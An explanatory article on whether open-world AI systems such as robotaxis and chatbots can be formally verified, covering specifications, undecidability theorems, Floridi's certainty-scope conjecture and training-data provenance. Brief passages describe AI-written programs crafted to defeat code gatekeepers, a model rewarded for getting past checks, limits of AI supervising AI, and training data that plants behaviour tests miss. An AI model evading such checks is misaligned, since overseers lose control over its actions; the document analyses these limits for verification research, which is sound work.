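# Can AI systems in the open world be verified as trustworthy, or only trusted within a defined scope?

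## What it means to verify an AI system in an open world

Verifying a system means showing that it meets a precise statement of what it must and must not do. Engineers do this for computer chips and aircraft controllers, whose working conditions they know well. Verification is harder for AI systems that work in an open world, where they can meet situations their designers did not list or model. A robotaxi, or driverless taxi, shares the street with whatever turns up on it. A general language model, the type of program inside chatbots such as ChatGPT, replies to any text a user types. Researchers disagree about whether anyone can prove such systems trustworthy without limit, or whether people can at best rely on them within a stated scope of particular tasks, inputs and conditions.

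### Trust and trustworthiness

*Trustworthy AI Software Engineers* (2026), a paper about AI that writes code, treats trust as a human decision or disposition to rely on a system in a given context, and trustworthiness as the properties that justify relying on it. Either can exist without the other. A passenger who falls asleep in a robotaxi with a failing sensor trusts it too much, and a passenger who refuses to ride in a sound one trusts it too little. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) calls these errors overtrust and undertrust, and uses the researchers Lee and See's term "calibrated trust" for confidence that matches what a system can do. Evidence that raises confidence in a bad system therefore has no value as evidence. The philosopher Onora O'Neill similarly argues in Gresham College's *What makes a Good Auditor* that forms of audit that encourage trust in the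 untrustworthy are not worth having.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* distinguishes two-place trust, in which one party simply trusts another, from three-place trust, in which one party trusts another to do a particular thing. For example, someone with three-place trust in a robotaxi may trust it to cross a city centre at noon and have no opinion about it on a mountain road in snow. Much of the dispute over open-world AI is about whether a machine could ever earn two-place trust.

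In *Trustworthy AI*, Wing (2020) starts with six properties of a trustworthy system that came out of two decades of work on ordinary computing: reliability (the system does the right thing), safety (it does no harm), security against attack, privacy, availability and usability. For AI she adds an open-ended list: accuracy on data new to the system, robustness (how sensitive the output is to a change in the input), fairness, accountability, transparency, interpretability, and ethics in how people collect the data and use the results.

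Other lists partly overlap with Wing's. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US standards agency, lists seven characteristics, including resilience, the ability to withstand unexpected events or degrade safely. *Trustworthiness Assurance Assessment for High-Risk AI-Based Systems* (Stettinger, Weissensteiner and Khastgir, 2024) sets out the European Union's seven requirements, which include human oversight and environmental well-being, neither of which Wing names. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2025), a review of papers from two conferences on AI and society, found that researchers also disagree about the basis of trustworthiness. Some look for it in systems whose workings people can inspect, while others look for it in demonstrated reliability, even when the workings are opaque.

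No AI system can fully meet every criterion for trustworthiness. Wing notes that some reasonable definitions of fairness contradict each other, and that transparency and ethics may never have a mathematical definition. A proof can cover only properties that someone has defined exactly. Collision avoidance is easier to define this way than ethics, which is one reason driving comes up so often in this literature.

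### Specification, verification and validation

A specification is a property written down as a precise statement of what a system must or must not do. Engineers verify a system by checking whether it meets the specification, and validate it by checking whether the specification was the right one. NASA phrases the two checks as questions: "Was the end product realized right?" and "Was the right end product realized?"

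A car can satisfy its specification and still be unsafe. *AI in Open Worlds* (Dietterich, 2024) describes a vehicle that must keep at least two metres from pedestrians. A pedestrian jumps out of its way, and the vehicle detects no violation, although there would have been one without the jump. Engineers could prove that this car always obeys the two-metre rule, and it could still be dangerous, because the rule doesn't account for who did the avoiding.

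A system can also fail even when its software meets its specification. *From Trust-by-Design to Continuous Trust in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that a human mistake or a broken device can make a process fail even if its software has been proven correct.

Such a proof is the product of formal verification: a mathematical demonstration that a model of a system meets its specification for every input covered. Wing writes the basic task as

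M ⊨ P

where M is the program (or a model of it), P is the property, and the symbol ⊨ means "satisfies". Suppose M is a program whose parts share data and P is the absence of deadlock, a state in which the parts wait for one another forever. A proof then covers every possible run, and nobody has to test the runs one by one. If P is false, the attempt may turn up a counterexample, a particular case in which the program goes wrong. For a program that interacts with its surroundings the task becomes

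E, M ⊨ P

with E a description of the environment. In Wing's example M is a self-driving car and E is the traffic, roads, pedestrians and buildings around it. Whatever the proof establishes about a real street depends on E, and people have to write E.

### Closed and open worlds

For some machines E is easy to write. An eight-digit pocket calculator with four operations can receive about 40 quadrillion different problems. Testing them all at a billion a second would take more than a year, but the designer can describe them all in one sentence, and arithmetic determines the right answer to each. This is a closed world, but only for the arithmetic, because the description doesn't cover faults such as a cracked circuit board.

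Dietterich explains the difference with nested spaces of situations. The possible universe contains everything that could happen and is presumably unbounded. The known universe is the part the designer knows about, and the modelled universe is the part the system can represent with its features or vocabulary. For the calculator's arithmetic, all three coincide with the task.

In the closed-world method that Dietterich describes, engineers building a robotaxi define its operational design domain (the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which it is designed to work), list the known hazards, put a safety margin around each, and build the best controller that respects the margins. The result is robust against the listed hazards, but the car may encounter others. Someone may ride past on a OneWheel, a motorised board with a single wheel in the middle, which the car's software may have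 no category for. The car itself may also change, through a flat tyre or a loss of power steering. A designer may know that OneWheels exist while the car has no way to represent one, so the gap between the known and the modelled universe can cause an accident, as can the gap between the possible and the known.

One of Dietterich's own projects shows how much this matters in practice. His team trained a program to identify freshwater insects from photographs, using 100 specimens from each of 54 groups. The program reached about 90% accuracy in this closed world, where every insect belonged to one of the 54 groups. But the United States has some 1,200 species of freshwater insect and the world about 76,000, and a scoop from a stream also brings up leaves and trash. When the team estimated how well the program could tell new kinds from the 54 in its training data, the error rate was 20%, and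 Dietterich judged the program unusable until someone dealt with the problem.

In Dietterich's account, the modelled universe of general language models is nearly identical to the known universe, which is a great advance on a program with 54 categories. The possible universe still extends beyond the known universe. Even when a model can represent a situation, it may handle it badly because, as Dietterich adds, what it has learned may be unreliable.

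Both running cases depend on neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. Training runs examples through the network and adjusts these values until the outputs are close to the desired ones. Once the network is in use, the values normally stay fixed, and most of the inputs are ones it has never processed before.

That second step relies on the new inputs resembling the old ones. A difference between the data on which people built or tested a system and the data it meets in use is a distribution shift. Snow is a distribution shift for a car trained in Arizona, and so is next year's slang for a language model. Wing handles the matter by adding the data, D, to the formula:

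D, M ⊨ P

This makes the assumption explicit but not safe to rely on. D has to cover unseen data, and describing that data requires assumptions, quite possibly the same ones made when building M. Wing calls this a "seemingly logical deadlock" and suggests checking the description of D separately, using statistical methods. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) go further in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, saying that engineers should assume a shift will occur because powerful AI is itself likely to create unprecedented situations.

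### Three strengths of claim

The claim "this car will not hit a pedestrian" could mean at least three different things, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

**A proof for all inputs** would show that the sentence is true in every situation. The sentence is false of any moving car, because if a child runs out from behind a van one metre ahead of a car travelling at 36 km/h, no software can stop the car in time. Engineers can prove a related claim, for instance that whenever the detection software reports a pedestrian in the car's path, the control software orders full braking. That may well hold for every input the control software can receive, but it applies to actual pedestrians only when the detection software reports them correctly. Dalrymple and colleagues put specifications that hold across "all possible worlds" at the top of their scale of safety. They think such rigour may suit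 a car's sensors but rule it out for social phenomena, which on a street would include what pedestrians decide to do.

**A conditional guarantee** holds only while its stated assumptions hold. For the same car at 36 km/h, or ten metres per second, the assumptions might be that it detects every pedestrian, starts braking within half a second and slows by at least five metres per second every second. It then travels at most five metres before the brakes act and at most ten more before it stops. So it will not hit anyone who stays out of its path until it has stopped, or who is standing in that path more than fifteen metres ahead when the car detects them. This is a theorem, so driving cannot refute it, but the assumptions can fail, for example on ice. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes formal verification in the same way, as a 100% guarantee given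 specified assumptions.

Dalrymple and colleagues give the simplest calculation of how quickly doubt about the assumptions weakens the guarantee. If the description of the world is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a property proved over n steps should hold in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in a million and ten steps a second, this guaranteed minimum falls to about 90% in under three hours of driving. The true probability may be much higher, since most errors in the description would hurt nobody.

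**A statistical estimate** replaces certainty with a number for how often the sentence will be false. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a car that drives a million miles without a test driver having to intervene, and so probably fails less than once in a million miles. That conclusion is far from certain, because a car that failed at random, once per million miles on average, would still have a better than one-in-three chance of driving a million miles without a failure. The inference also assumes that future miles will be like those already driven. Dalrymple and colleagues note that human drivers might grow more aggressive around self-driving cars once they are used to them, in which case the car's record would no longer be a reliable guide to how often it will fail.

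For a language model, the corresponding claim might be "this chatbot will never give harmful advice". This is hard to verify at any strength, because whether advice turns out to be harmful depends on facts about the person who follows it, as Dalrymple and colleagues observe, and because people disagree about what counts as harm. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) makes a general distinction between technical and non-technical systems. In a technical system, such as a controller that turns a measured distance into a speed, a mathematical rule settles whether the output is correct. A language model is a non-technical system, because somebody has to interpret its words to judge them. Even "Paris", as the answer to a question about the capital of France, is correct only because of what the words mean. For properties like harmlessness, the evidence is therefore mostly statistical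 and based on scores from human judges.

People who make claims about AI systems often don't say which kind they are making. In *Towards Trustworthy AI Agents through Ontologies, Knowledge Graphs and Agent Memory Management* (Tzitzikas, Ntarmos and colleagues, 2026), the speakers at a summit in Crete ask that each capability of an AI agent come with its level of assurance, "statistical, semantic or formal", and its limits.

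### What "perfect" would mean, and the answers on offer

NIST describes trustworthiness as a spectrum, so "perfectly trustworthy" has no obvious meaning. One definite meaning is that a system never violates a stated specification across an unlimited range of situations. Allowing a few violations would make the claim statistical, and limiting the range would make it a claim about a scope. Under this definition, a single counterexample disproves the claim, but, as Sifakis stresses, no finite number of passed tests can prove it.

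Ordinary engineering requires less. The standards that NIST quotes define reliability as performance "under given conditions" and safety as the absence of danger "under defined conditions", so both definitions already include a scope. Safety-critical industries also allow some failures. Sifakis gives their requirement as around 10⁻⁸ failures per hour. At that rate, a fleet of ten thousand cars running day and night would have one failure about every fourteen months. Wing does not want proofs over all possible data, because a learned model is only meant to work on the kinds of data that the real world produces.

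Researchers differ on how close anyone can come to the perfect claim for a system in an open world, and on what should replace it where it can't be achieved. Some offer impossibility theorems. The oldest of these concern undecidability, the fact that no single procedure can settle certain questions about every program, and *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) belongs to the same tradition. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that strong guarantees are feasible if engineers prove them relative to an explicit model of the world. When the system itself is too opaque, they allow the proof to cover its individual outputs instead. The Singapore Consensus holds that present methods cannot give strong assurance about the behaviour of the most advanced systems, though further work may. Sifakis thinks comprehensive formal validation is currently out of reach for systems of many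 autonomous agents, and would combine learned components with explicit knowledge and conventional systems engineering.

Other proposals allow for surprises. For self-driving cars, Dalrymple and colleagues want monitors that check during the drive whether the assumptions still hold, and a backup system that follows a smaller set of safety rules when they don't. *From Trust-by-Design to Continuous Trust in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* examines how people could keep establishing trust while a system runs, where a proof before use is not enough. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) defines trustworthiness as the capability to keep explicit, predefined commitments in a given context. Under that definition, nobody can judge whether a robotaxi is trustworthy until its makers have specified what it is supposed to do and where.

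## What impossibility theorems rule out, and what they leave open

Once the makers of a robotaxi or a chatbot have written an exact specification, they might want a checker, a program that takes the code of any AI system and reports, always correctly and in finite time, whether the system meets the specification. Mathematicians have known since 1953 that no such checker can exist for almost any specification about behaviour. Several recent papers conclude from this result, or from related theorems, that nobody can ever verify a powerful AI system as safe. The theorems are correct, but that conclusion usually needs further assumptions, some of which a designer can reject.

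### Rice's theorem

The 1953 result builds on Alan Turing's work on the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will ever stop running on a given input. If a checker D could always do this correctly, someone could write a program G that takes the code of any program and uses D to check whether that program halts when given its own code as input. G then loops forever if D answers "halts", and stops if D answers "does not halt". When G is run on its own code, it does the opposite of what D answers, so D is wrong about this run and cannot exist as described.

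Henry Gordon Rice extended this from halting to other properties that depend only on what a program computes, meaning which output (if any) it gives for each input. Rice's theorem is that if some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has the property.

The proof turns a checker for P into a checker for halting. In the version that Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, reproduces, q is some program that has P, and a program that never outputs anything lacks P. (If the silent program has P, the two swap roles.) Take any program x and any input w, and build a new program M′ that does the following when it receives an input y:

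1. It runs x on w, ignoring y.
2. If that run ever stops, it returns whatever q returns on y.

If x halts on w, then M′ computes exactly what q computes, and so it has P. If x runs forever, M′ never gets to the second step, outputs nothing and lacks P. In short:

M′ has P ⟺ x halts on w

Anyone with a checker for P could run it on M′ to learn whether x halts on w, but Turing showed that no method can do this for every x and w.

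The theorem doesn't apply to properties of a program's text. Anyone can count the lines in a program or search it for a forbidden command. But safety depends mostly on what a system does.

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, extends the argument to actions. In the paper's example, a gatekeeper reads the code of every small program that an AI assistant submits, and approves or refuses it. The forbidden action is opening a safe. One program checks the even numbers from 4 upwards for one that is not the sum of two primes, and opens the safe if it finds one. It is harmless if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which Pérez-Acle describes as an open problem. Although the program is short and readable, a gatekeeper would have to prove the conjecture to certify it as safe.

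Pérez-Acle also shows that violations of some rules are easier to confirm than compliance. A gatekeeper can confirm every violation of "never open the safe" by running the program until the safe opens, but no method of checking evidence can confirm every program that complies. But for "every request eventually gets an answer", no method can confirm all the compliant programs or all the violating ones, because an unanswered request may just be slow. The same holds for a confidentiality rule that a program's published output must not depend on a secret.

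The gatekeeper could settle for a list of approval rules that is never wrong but may be incomplete. Such a list always misses some safe program. Pérez-Acle constructs a program that searches for a proof of its own safety under those rules and opens the safe if it finds one. Rules that are never wrong can't approve this program, because it would then open the safe. So the search never succeeds, the safe stays shut, and the rules fail to approve a harmless program. If the rules take up n bits, the program they miss is also only about n bits long.

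### A system that must abstain

A program that refers to its own checker also drives the main result of *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*. Its authors, Rina Panigrahy and Vatsal Sharan, define three properties of an AI system strictly:

- A system is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer. It may abstain, so a system that always replies "don't know" is accurate.
- People trust a system if they assume that it is accurate. The assumption may come from a proof or from tests, and it may be false.
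- A system reasons at human level if it can solve, with some probability above zero, every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

No system can have all three. In the simplest version of the proof, a system A must say whether programs are "well-behaved", meaning that they always stop. A itself always finishes and always gives the same answer to the same question. A program G runs A on G's own code. If A answers "well-behaved", G loops forever. If A answers anything else, G stops at once.

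An accurate A can't answer "well-behaved", because G would then loop and the answer would be wrong. Any other response makes G stop, so G is well-behaved. "Not well-behaved" would therefore also be wrong, and A has to abstain. But anyone who trusts A can follow this short proof and conclude that G stops. They can solve a problem that A can't, so A does not reason at human level.

The argument requires the assumption that people trust A. Someone with no opinion about A can conclude only that G stops if A is accurate. If people trust an inaccurate A, their "proof" may lead them to a false belief, since A might answer "well-behaved" and send G into its loop.

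Panigrahy and Sharan then drop the requirement that A always finishes. Their full construction never runs A. The program G takes as input a program P and a trace, which is a step-by-step record of A examining P. G can always check a trace in finite time, even if A might never finish producing one. If the trace is valid and ends with the verdict "well-behaved", G runs P on that same input and returns a different result from P's. Otherwise G stops. If A is accurate, every P that it approves finishes, so G always finishes too. But an accurate A can never approve G. If it did, someone could feed G its own code with the trace of that approval, and G would have to return a result different from its own. The argument also covers systems that answer at random, because any answer with a probability above zero has a possible trace.

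Training a better system doesn't remove the problem. A successor A′ may classify the old G correctly, but the same construction produces a new program that A′ cannot classify correctly. The result extends to other properties, such as whether a program ever enters a harmful state, as long as A always finishes and never enters such a state itself.

Panigrahy and Sharan extend the theorem to systems that only have to give reasonable probabilities, not perfectly accurate answers. They call a system A calibrated if, whenever it answers "halts" with probability p above zero, the program's true probability of halting is within 0.25 of p. (A similar condition covers "does not halt".) Their counterexample is a program that runs A many times on the program's own code to estimate whether A answers "halts" more than half the time. If so, the program loops, and if not, it stops. The estimate is right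 at least 99% of the time whenever p differs from one half.

If p is 0.8, the program almost always loops, so 0.8 is far too high. If p is 0.3, the program almost always halts, so 0.3 is far too low. If p is exactly one half, the estimation usually never finishes, so the program halts at most 10% of the time and A is wrong again. A calibrated system can therefore never answer "halts" about this program. The program then halts at least 99% of the time, and anyone who trusts A's calibration can prove this.

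These are worst-case results. Panigrahy and Sharan point out that a system that fails on their programs could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They also don't claim that human reasoning is superior in general, which would require humans to be sure that their own reasoning is sound. Their definition of human-level reasoning is demanding, since one unsolved problem is enough to fail it. The theorem hardly matters for a robotaxi, because braking for a pedestrian doesn't require deciding whether arbitrary programs stop. It is more relevant to a chatbot, since a user can paste in any program, including one that calls the chatbot. But the theorem still allows a system to be both accurate and rightly trusted, as long as it sometimes answers "don't know" to problems that people can solve.

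### Systems that rewrite themselves

So far the system under examination has stayed the same. Gumbau Mezquita asks whether a safety certificate still holds after a system modifies itself. Let Φ be an update rule, which takes the code of a program and returns the code of its successor. Gumbau Mezquita proves that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program keeps its safety status under Φ. Keeping its safety status under Φ is itself a property of what a program computes, and some programs have it while others lack it, so Rice's theorem applies again.

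Gumbau Mezquita concludes from this that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can remain certified. The paper's definition of general intelligence includes self-modification, so on this view only narrow systems could have lasting guarantees.

The paper's conclusion goes further than its theorem, as its example shows. In the example, a program counts as safe if it answers every input, and the update deletes every answer except the one to input 0. This update makes every safe program unsafe, so anyone who knows that a program is safe today can predict that it will be unsafe after the update. The only undecidable question left is whether the program is safe today, which was already known to be undecidable.

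Some update rules, though not all, make it hard to predict whether a safe program will stay safe after it modifies itself. Suppose "safe" means that a program answers question 0, and the update replaces all of its answers with its current answer to question 1. Knowing that the program is safe today doesn't help, because its safety after the update depends on whether it would ever answer question 1, which is a halting problem.

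The theorem also assumes that Φ turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one, but a designer can choose update rules that never do. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that the theorem may not apply if designers permit only a small, fixed set of changes, though the system then loses some capacity to improve itself. For example, a robotaxi's speed limiter could sit outside the part of the software that updates can alter. The car's route planning could then change every week, and a proof that the limiter caps its speed at 50 km/h would still hold, so the car would keep its certificate.

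Gumbau Mezquita also considers re-checking the system after each update. The system then has to wait for the result, or it will act for a while in a version that nobody has certified. Waiting may be acceptable for a language model with a new release every few weeks, but it is much less practical for software that rewrites itself while driving.

The paper argues that having a second AI supervise the first only moves the difficulty to the supervisor, because a supervisor able to follow everything a general system does must be just as general, and so just as hard to certify. This objection is fair if the supervisor must determine on its own whether any given system is safe. It is weaker if the supervised system must supply a proof of its safety, since a simple program can check a proof that it could never have found.

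### Systems that always halt

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) accepts that, by Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI system will satisfy a given judge on every input. A judge here is a function that takes an input and an output and returns "true" if the output is acceptable. Because this limit applies to arbitrary systems, the paper argues that engineers should build systems that have the desired property from the start, instead of trying to certify whatever system they happen to have.

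Melo and colleagues propose a method that resembles a set of axioms. Engineers start with a few components that provably have a required property, and a few ways of combining components that provably preserve it. They can build infinitely many systems by these rules, all of which have the property. The researchers want halting to be one of the required properties.

This works well for halting. Each layer of an ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of operations, such as additions and multiplications, so a stack of layers does too. In the two running cases, a car's vision network always returns a result for each image, and a chatbot that stops after a set number of words always finishes. Safe behaviour is much harder to build up this way, because safe parts may be unsafe in combination. For example, one controller might brake to keep its distance from the car in front, while another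 might accelerate to keep its distance from the car behind. Even if each is safe alone, the combination needs its own safety proof.

Halting does make verification decidable. If a network always halts and its input has L bits, engineers could in principle use the judge to check all 2ᴸ possible inputs. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that this is intractable. Even an eight-character prompt, at eight bits per character, allows 2⁶⁴ inputs, and checking a billion per second would take more than 580 years.

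Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right must sometimes take nearly as long as running the program it checks. If a program may run for at most T steps, a checker can determine what it does by running it for T steps. But someone can write a short program that runs the checker on the program's own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicted. If the checker finishes well before T steps, its prediction about this program is wrong. Faster checkers therefore have to abstain or make mistakes on some programs.

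Gumbau Mezquita raises a different objection to the halting proposal. Checking one particular finite system may be possible, but no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary safety condition holds across all finite systems, a result that goes back to Boris Trakhtenbrot. This matters if a system's updates could turn it into any finite machine. It does not rule out certifying a manufacturer's three models of car, because that requires checking only three particular systems.

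To avoid checking every input in advance, Melo and colleagues suggest running the judge on each output as it appears and replacing it with an acceptable default whenever the judge disapproves. The combined system then satisfies the judge by construction. They require that an acceptable output exists for every input, which is plausible for a chatbot that can decline to answer, but a car on an icy bridge with a lorry close behind may have no acceptable action. They also say that the main practical difficulty is defining the judge.

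### One checker for every program, or one proof for one program

The proposal to build only provable systems contains the main reply to the impossibility theorems. Two claims are easy to confuse:

- There is one checker that gives the right verdict on every program.
- There is one useful program, together with a proof that it meets its specification.

Rice's theorem refutes the first claim but has no bearing on the second. Every proof described above starts from a checker and then constructs a program to defeat it. A designer has no reason to build that program. An engineer who can't prove that a braking controller is safe can discard it and write a simpler one. The discarded controller may well have been safe but impossible to prove safe, in which case the engineer has lost a usable design without putting anyone in danger.

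Undecidability applies to questions about infinite sets of programs, not to questions about a single program. For any one program, either an algorithm that always prints "safe" or one that always prints "unsafe" gives the right answer. The difficulty is knowing which one, and a proof about that program would settle it.

Yampolskiy (2020) argues in *On Controllability of AI* that nobody can make advanced AI completely safe, but he accepts that a fixed program for playing tic-tac-toe can be fully verified from its source code. He also quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's warning that declaring safe AI impossible is a claim about every possible design for a mind, which a single counterexample would refute. Yampolskiy's own argument concentrates on the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself.

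*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2026) argues from Turing's and Gödel's theorems that perfect alignment is mathematically unattainable for sufficiently general systems. Here too, a result about what no procedure can do for all systems doesn't show that every system in the class is misaligned, or that none of them has a proof of alignment.

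The result in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) would reach further if it held. It concerns single decisions, such as one steering command in one traffic scene. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints a description of it. Hasan proves that any fixed, reliable proof system has a threshold n for which it can't prove any statement of the form "this decision complies with the policy *and* its complexity exceeds n". Hasan infers that no verifier can certify all compliant decisions of high complexity.

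The inference fails because the unprovable part is the claim about complexity. Researchers have known since the 1970s that a fixed proof system can't establish that particular objects have very high complexity. Compliance may still be easy to prove. If the policy is that the commanded speed must stay below 50 km/h, a checker only has to compare one number with 50, however complicated the surrounding scene. Hasan recommends attaching a proof to each decision, which may be good engineering, but the theorem doesn't show that it's necessary.

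Programmers already use the freedom that the theorems leave. Pérez-Acle describes what a gatekeeper can still achieve as

O ⊆ A ⊆ P

where P is the set of all permitted programs, O is the set of programs that the gatekeeper is obliged to admit, and A is the set that it actually admits. If O is everything in P, the gatekeeper needs an exact test, and there may be none. If O is smaller, a simple test may do. The verifier for eBPF, a technology for running small extension programs inside an operating system's kernel, admits only programs that it can prove safe. It rejects the rest, including some safe ones. Under proof-carrying code, another such scheme, each program has to arrive with a proof that the receiving computer can check.

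The awkward programs also seem to be rare unless someone writes them on purpose. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions and tested each for a limited number of steps. Only 1.6% were unsafe. A test of 8 steps missed 30.2% of the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, but a test of 128 steps caught every unsafe program of any length. When programs were built to defeat particular gatekeepers, however, seven of the eight gatekeepers misjudged the program built to defeat them at every time limit tried. The eighth was right only because it ran each program for the full time.

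It isn't clear which of these findings applies better to AI. Engineers choose a robotaxi's braking controller, so it is neither random nor hostile, and they can choose one they understand. A language model that writes and runs its own code is closer to Pérez-Acle's assistant. An attacker may steer it, or training may have rewarded it for getting past checks, and either could lead it to write the programs that a gatekeeper handles worst. A strict gatekeeper can still refuse any program that comes without a proof, but it will then refuse some useful ones too.

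The reply shows that the theorems don't forbid a provably safe system, but it doesn't show that one exists with the abilities people want. Training selects a large neural network for its performance from an enormous number of possible networks, and the one that performs best may have no safety proof that anyone can find. The guaranteed safe AI programme of Dalrymple and colleagues depends on engineers achieving both strong performance and a proof of safety, and the impossibility theorems don't show how likely that is.

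### Floridi's conjecture about certainty and scope

This reply would not work against a limit that holds for each system separately. The philosopher Luciano Floridi proposed such a limit in 2025 in *A Conjecture on a Fundamental Trade-Off between Certainty and Scope*. He contrasts a pocket calculator, which is always right within a tiny domain, with a large language model, which accepts almost any text and sometimes makes mistakes. Floridi suspects that every AI system must give up certainty as it gains breadth, and that better technology will not remove this trade-off.

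The conjecture defines two quantities for a system M that turns inputs from a set I into outputs from a set O. Certainty is

C(M) = 1 − sup Pr[M(x) ≠ Spec(x)]

where Spec(x) is the correct output for input x, Pr is a probability, and "sup" picks out the highest error probability over all inputs x in I. Certainty is therefore the chance of a correct answer on the worst possible input. The second quantity, which Floridi calls mapping scope, is

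S(M) = K(I) + K(O)

the sum of the Kolmogorov complexities of the two sets. This is a measure of how rich the system's domain is. It differs from scope in the usual engineering sense, the range of conditions for which somebody makes a claim. The conjecture is that there is a single constant k, greater than 0 and less than 1, such that every "sufficiently expressive" system satisfies

C(M) × S(M) ≤ k

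Floridi draws two corollaries. If a system is perfectly certain (C(M) = 1), its scope is at most k. If its scope exceeds k, its certainty is below 1, so it has some rate of error that training and engineering cannot remove. In support, he cites Rice's theorem and machine learning results such as the "no free lunch" theorems, under which no learning method beats all others on every possible task. None of these implies the inequality, and Floridi presents it as unproved. He writes that, if forced to choose, he would expect it to be an "empirical regularity" rather than a theorem.

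The conjecture is false as a formula. *No Universal Hyperbola* (Immediato, 2025) gives one argument for each of the two versions of Kolmogorov complexity, because the conjecture doesn't specify which it uses.

In the prefix-free version, no valid program may be the beginning of another valid program. The empty program, which has zero bits, is the beginning of every program, so if it were valid, it would be the only one. Since a computer with a single program can't describe everything, the empty program isn't valid, and every description takes at least one bit. The system has a set of inputs and a set of outputs to describe, which gives S(M) ≥ 2.

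Now take any system with a certainty of at least 1/2. Dividing the conjectured inequality by C(M) gives

S(M) ≤ k / C(M) ≤ 2k < 2

because k is less than 1. The scope would have to be at least 2 bits and also less than 2 bits. For a perfectly certain system the clash is worse, since its scope would have to be below one bit. The calculator that Floridi uses to illustrate certainty already breaks the rule.

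Plain Kolmogorov complexity has no such minimum, so Immediato constructs a counterexample. Only finitely many objects have complexity below a given bound, but there are infinitely many finite sets, so for any k some finite set O has complexity greater than k. Choose any finite set of inputs, assign each input a correct output from O, and let M be a lookup table of these assignments. M is never wrong, so C(M) = 1, while S(M) is greater than k. Because k can be arbitrarily large, a bigger constant wouldn't fix the formula.

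Floridi could answer that a lookup table isn't "sufficiently expressive", a phrase that the conjecture never defines. Immediato anticipates this reply and points out that the counterexamples are finite systems, but so are the calculators and finite-vocabulary language models that motivate the conjecture. A definition that excluded finite systems would therefore exclude those too. A narrower definition that excluded only lookup tables might survive, but someone would have to write it. Immediato also notes that S(M), the measure of scope, is a number of bits, while k is a pure number. Measuring scope in bytes would divide its value by eight and could change whether a given system satisfies the law.

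The definitions have deeper problems than the value of k. The set of all texts of up to a million characters is vast, but its Kolmogorov complexity is small because that phrase is enough to describe it. By this measure, a chatbot that accepts any text may have a narrower scope than a lookup table with a few thousand random entries. The definition of certainty also has odd results. If a system always gives the same output for the same input, its error probability on each input is either 0 or 1. A vision system that misreads one image out of trillions then has a certainty of 0, the same as one that misreads them all. Floridi's motivating idea is also about proof, but C(M) measures how reliable a system is, whether or not anyone can prove it.

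Immediato's earlier paper, *Epistemic Trade-Off* (2025), called the underlying intuition compelling but objected that nobody could apply the formula, since no algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. The disproof shows that the product of these two quantities has no universal ceiling, but it doesn't refute that intuition. A lookup table for a finite list of questions lacks the breadth of a language model, so the disproof doesn't show that anyone can build a system that is both that broad and provably free of error.

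Some small-scale evidence fits Floridi's guess that the trade-off is a regularity. Pérez-Acle classified every possible machine with three, four and five internal states, and measured what share of the machines meeting each requirement would pass a very simple approval rule. The safety rule rejected any machine that contained the forbidden action anywhere. It never admitted an unsafe machine, but the share of safe machines it admitted fell from 71.9% to 47.3% as the machines grew. For confidentiality, the share fell from 35.3% to 10.9%. For the requirement that every request gets an answer, an equally simple rule stayed exact at every size. The declines reflect the crudeness of the rules, since an exact test exists for machines this small. Even so, greater complexity made simple rules reject a larger share of acceptable machines in two cases but not in the third, which is hard to reconcile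 with a universal law.

Floridi also draws practical advice from the conjecture. He favours systems in which a small verified core, such as a braking controller, works alongside learned components. He also thinks anyone who proposes a "no accidents" rule for cars on open roads should have to show that such a guarantee is possible, and that regulators would do better to require a level of risk they can measure and manage. This advice doesn't depend on the inequality, because no one could guarantee that a moving car will never have an accident anyway.

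## Training data and inputs of unknown origin

A hand-written braking controller contains only what its engineers put into it. The learned parts of a robotaxi or a chatbot get their behaviour from training data, and nobody has a complete account of where a large language model's data came from. Engineers use the term "provenance" for the record of where data came from and what people did to it. Gaps in provenance matter for verification because a few documents can teach a model a behaviour that ordinary tests never trigger.

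### What a full record would contain

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) sets a minimum for developers who train a model from scratch. They should record the sources, collection method and licence for each part of the training text. They should also record their rules for filtering and removing duplicates, the version of the dataset used in training, and any exceptions for particular sources. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2023), in *The Data Provenance Initiative*, add each dataset's creators, languages, topics and date.

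These fields describe whole datasets, but to check whether a model learned something from a particular web page, an investigator would need an entry for every document, with its author, address, copy date and all later changes. If a language model wrote the document, the entry would also have to identify that model and link to the record of its training data.

European law is much less demanding. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) calls the template for this summary a "common minimal baseline". The template has sections on public and private datasets, scraped pages, users' data, synthetic data and data processing (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI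 models*, 2026). The news site PYMNTS reports that developers have to list only the top 10% of scraped domain names by amount of data, or the top 5% if the company is small.

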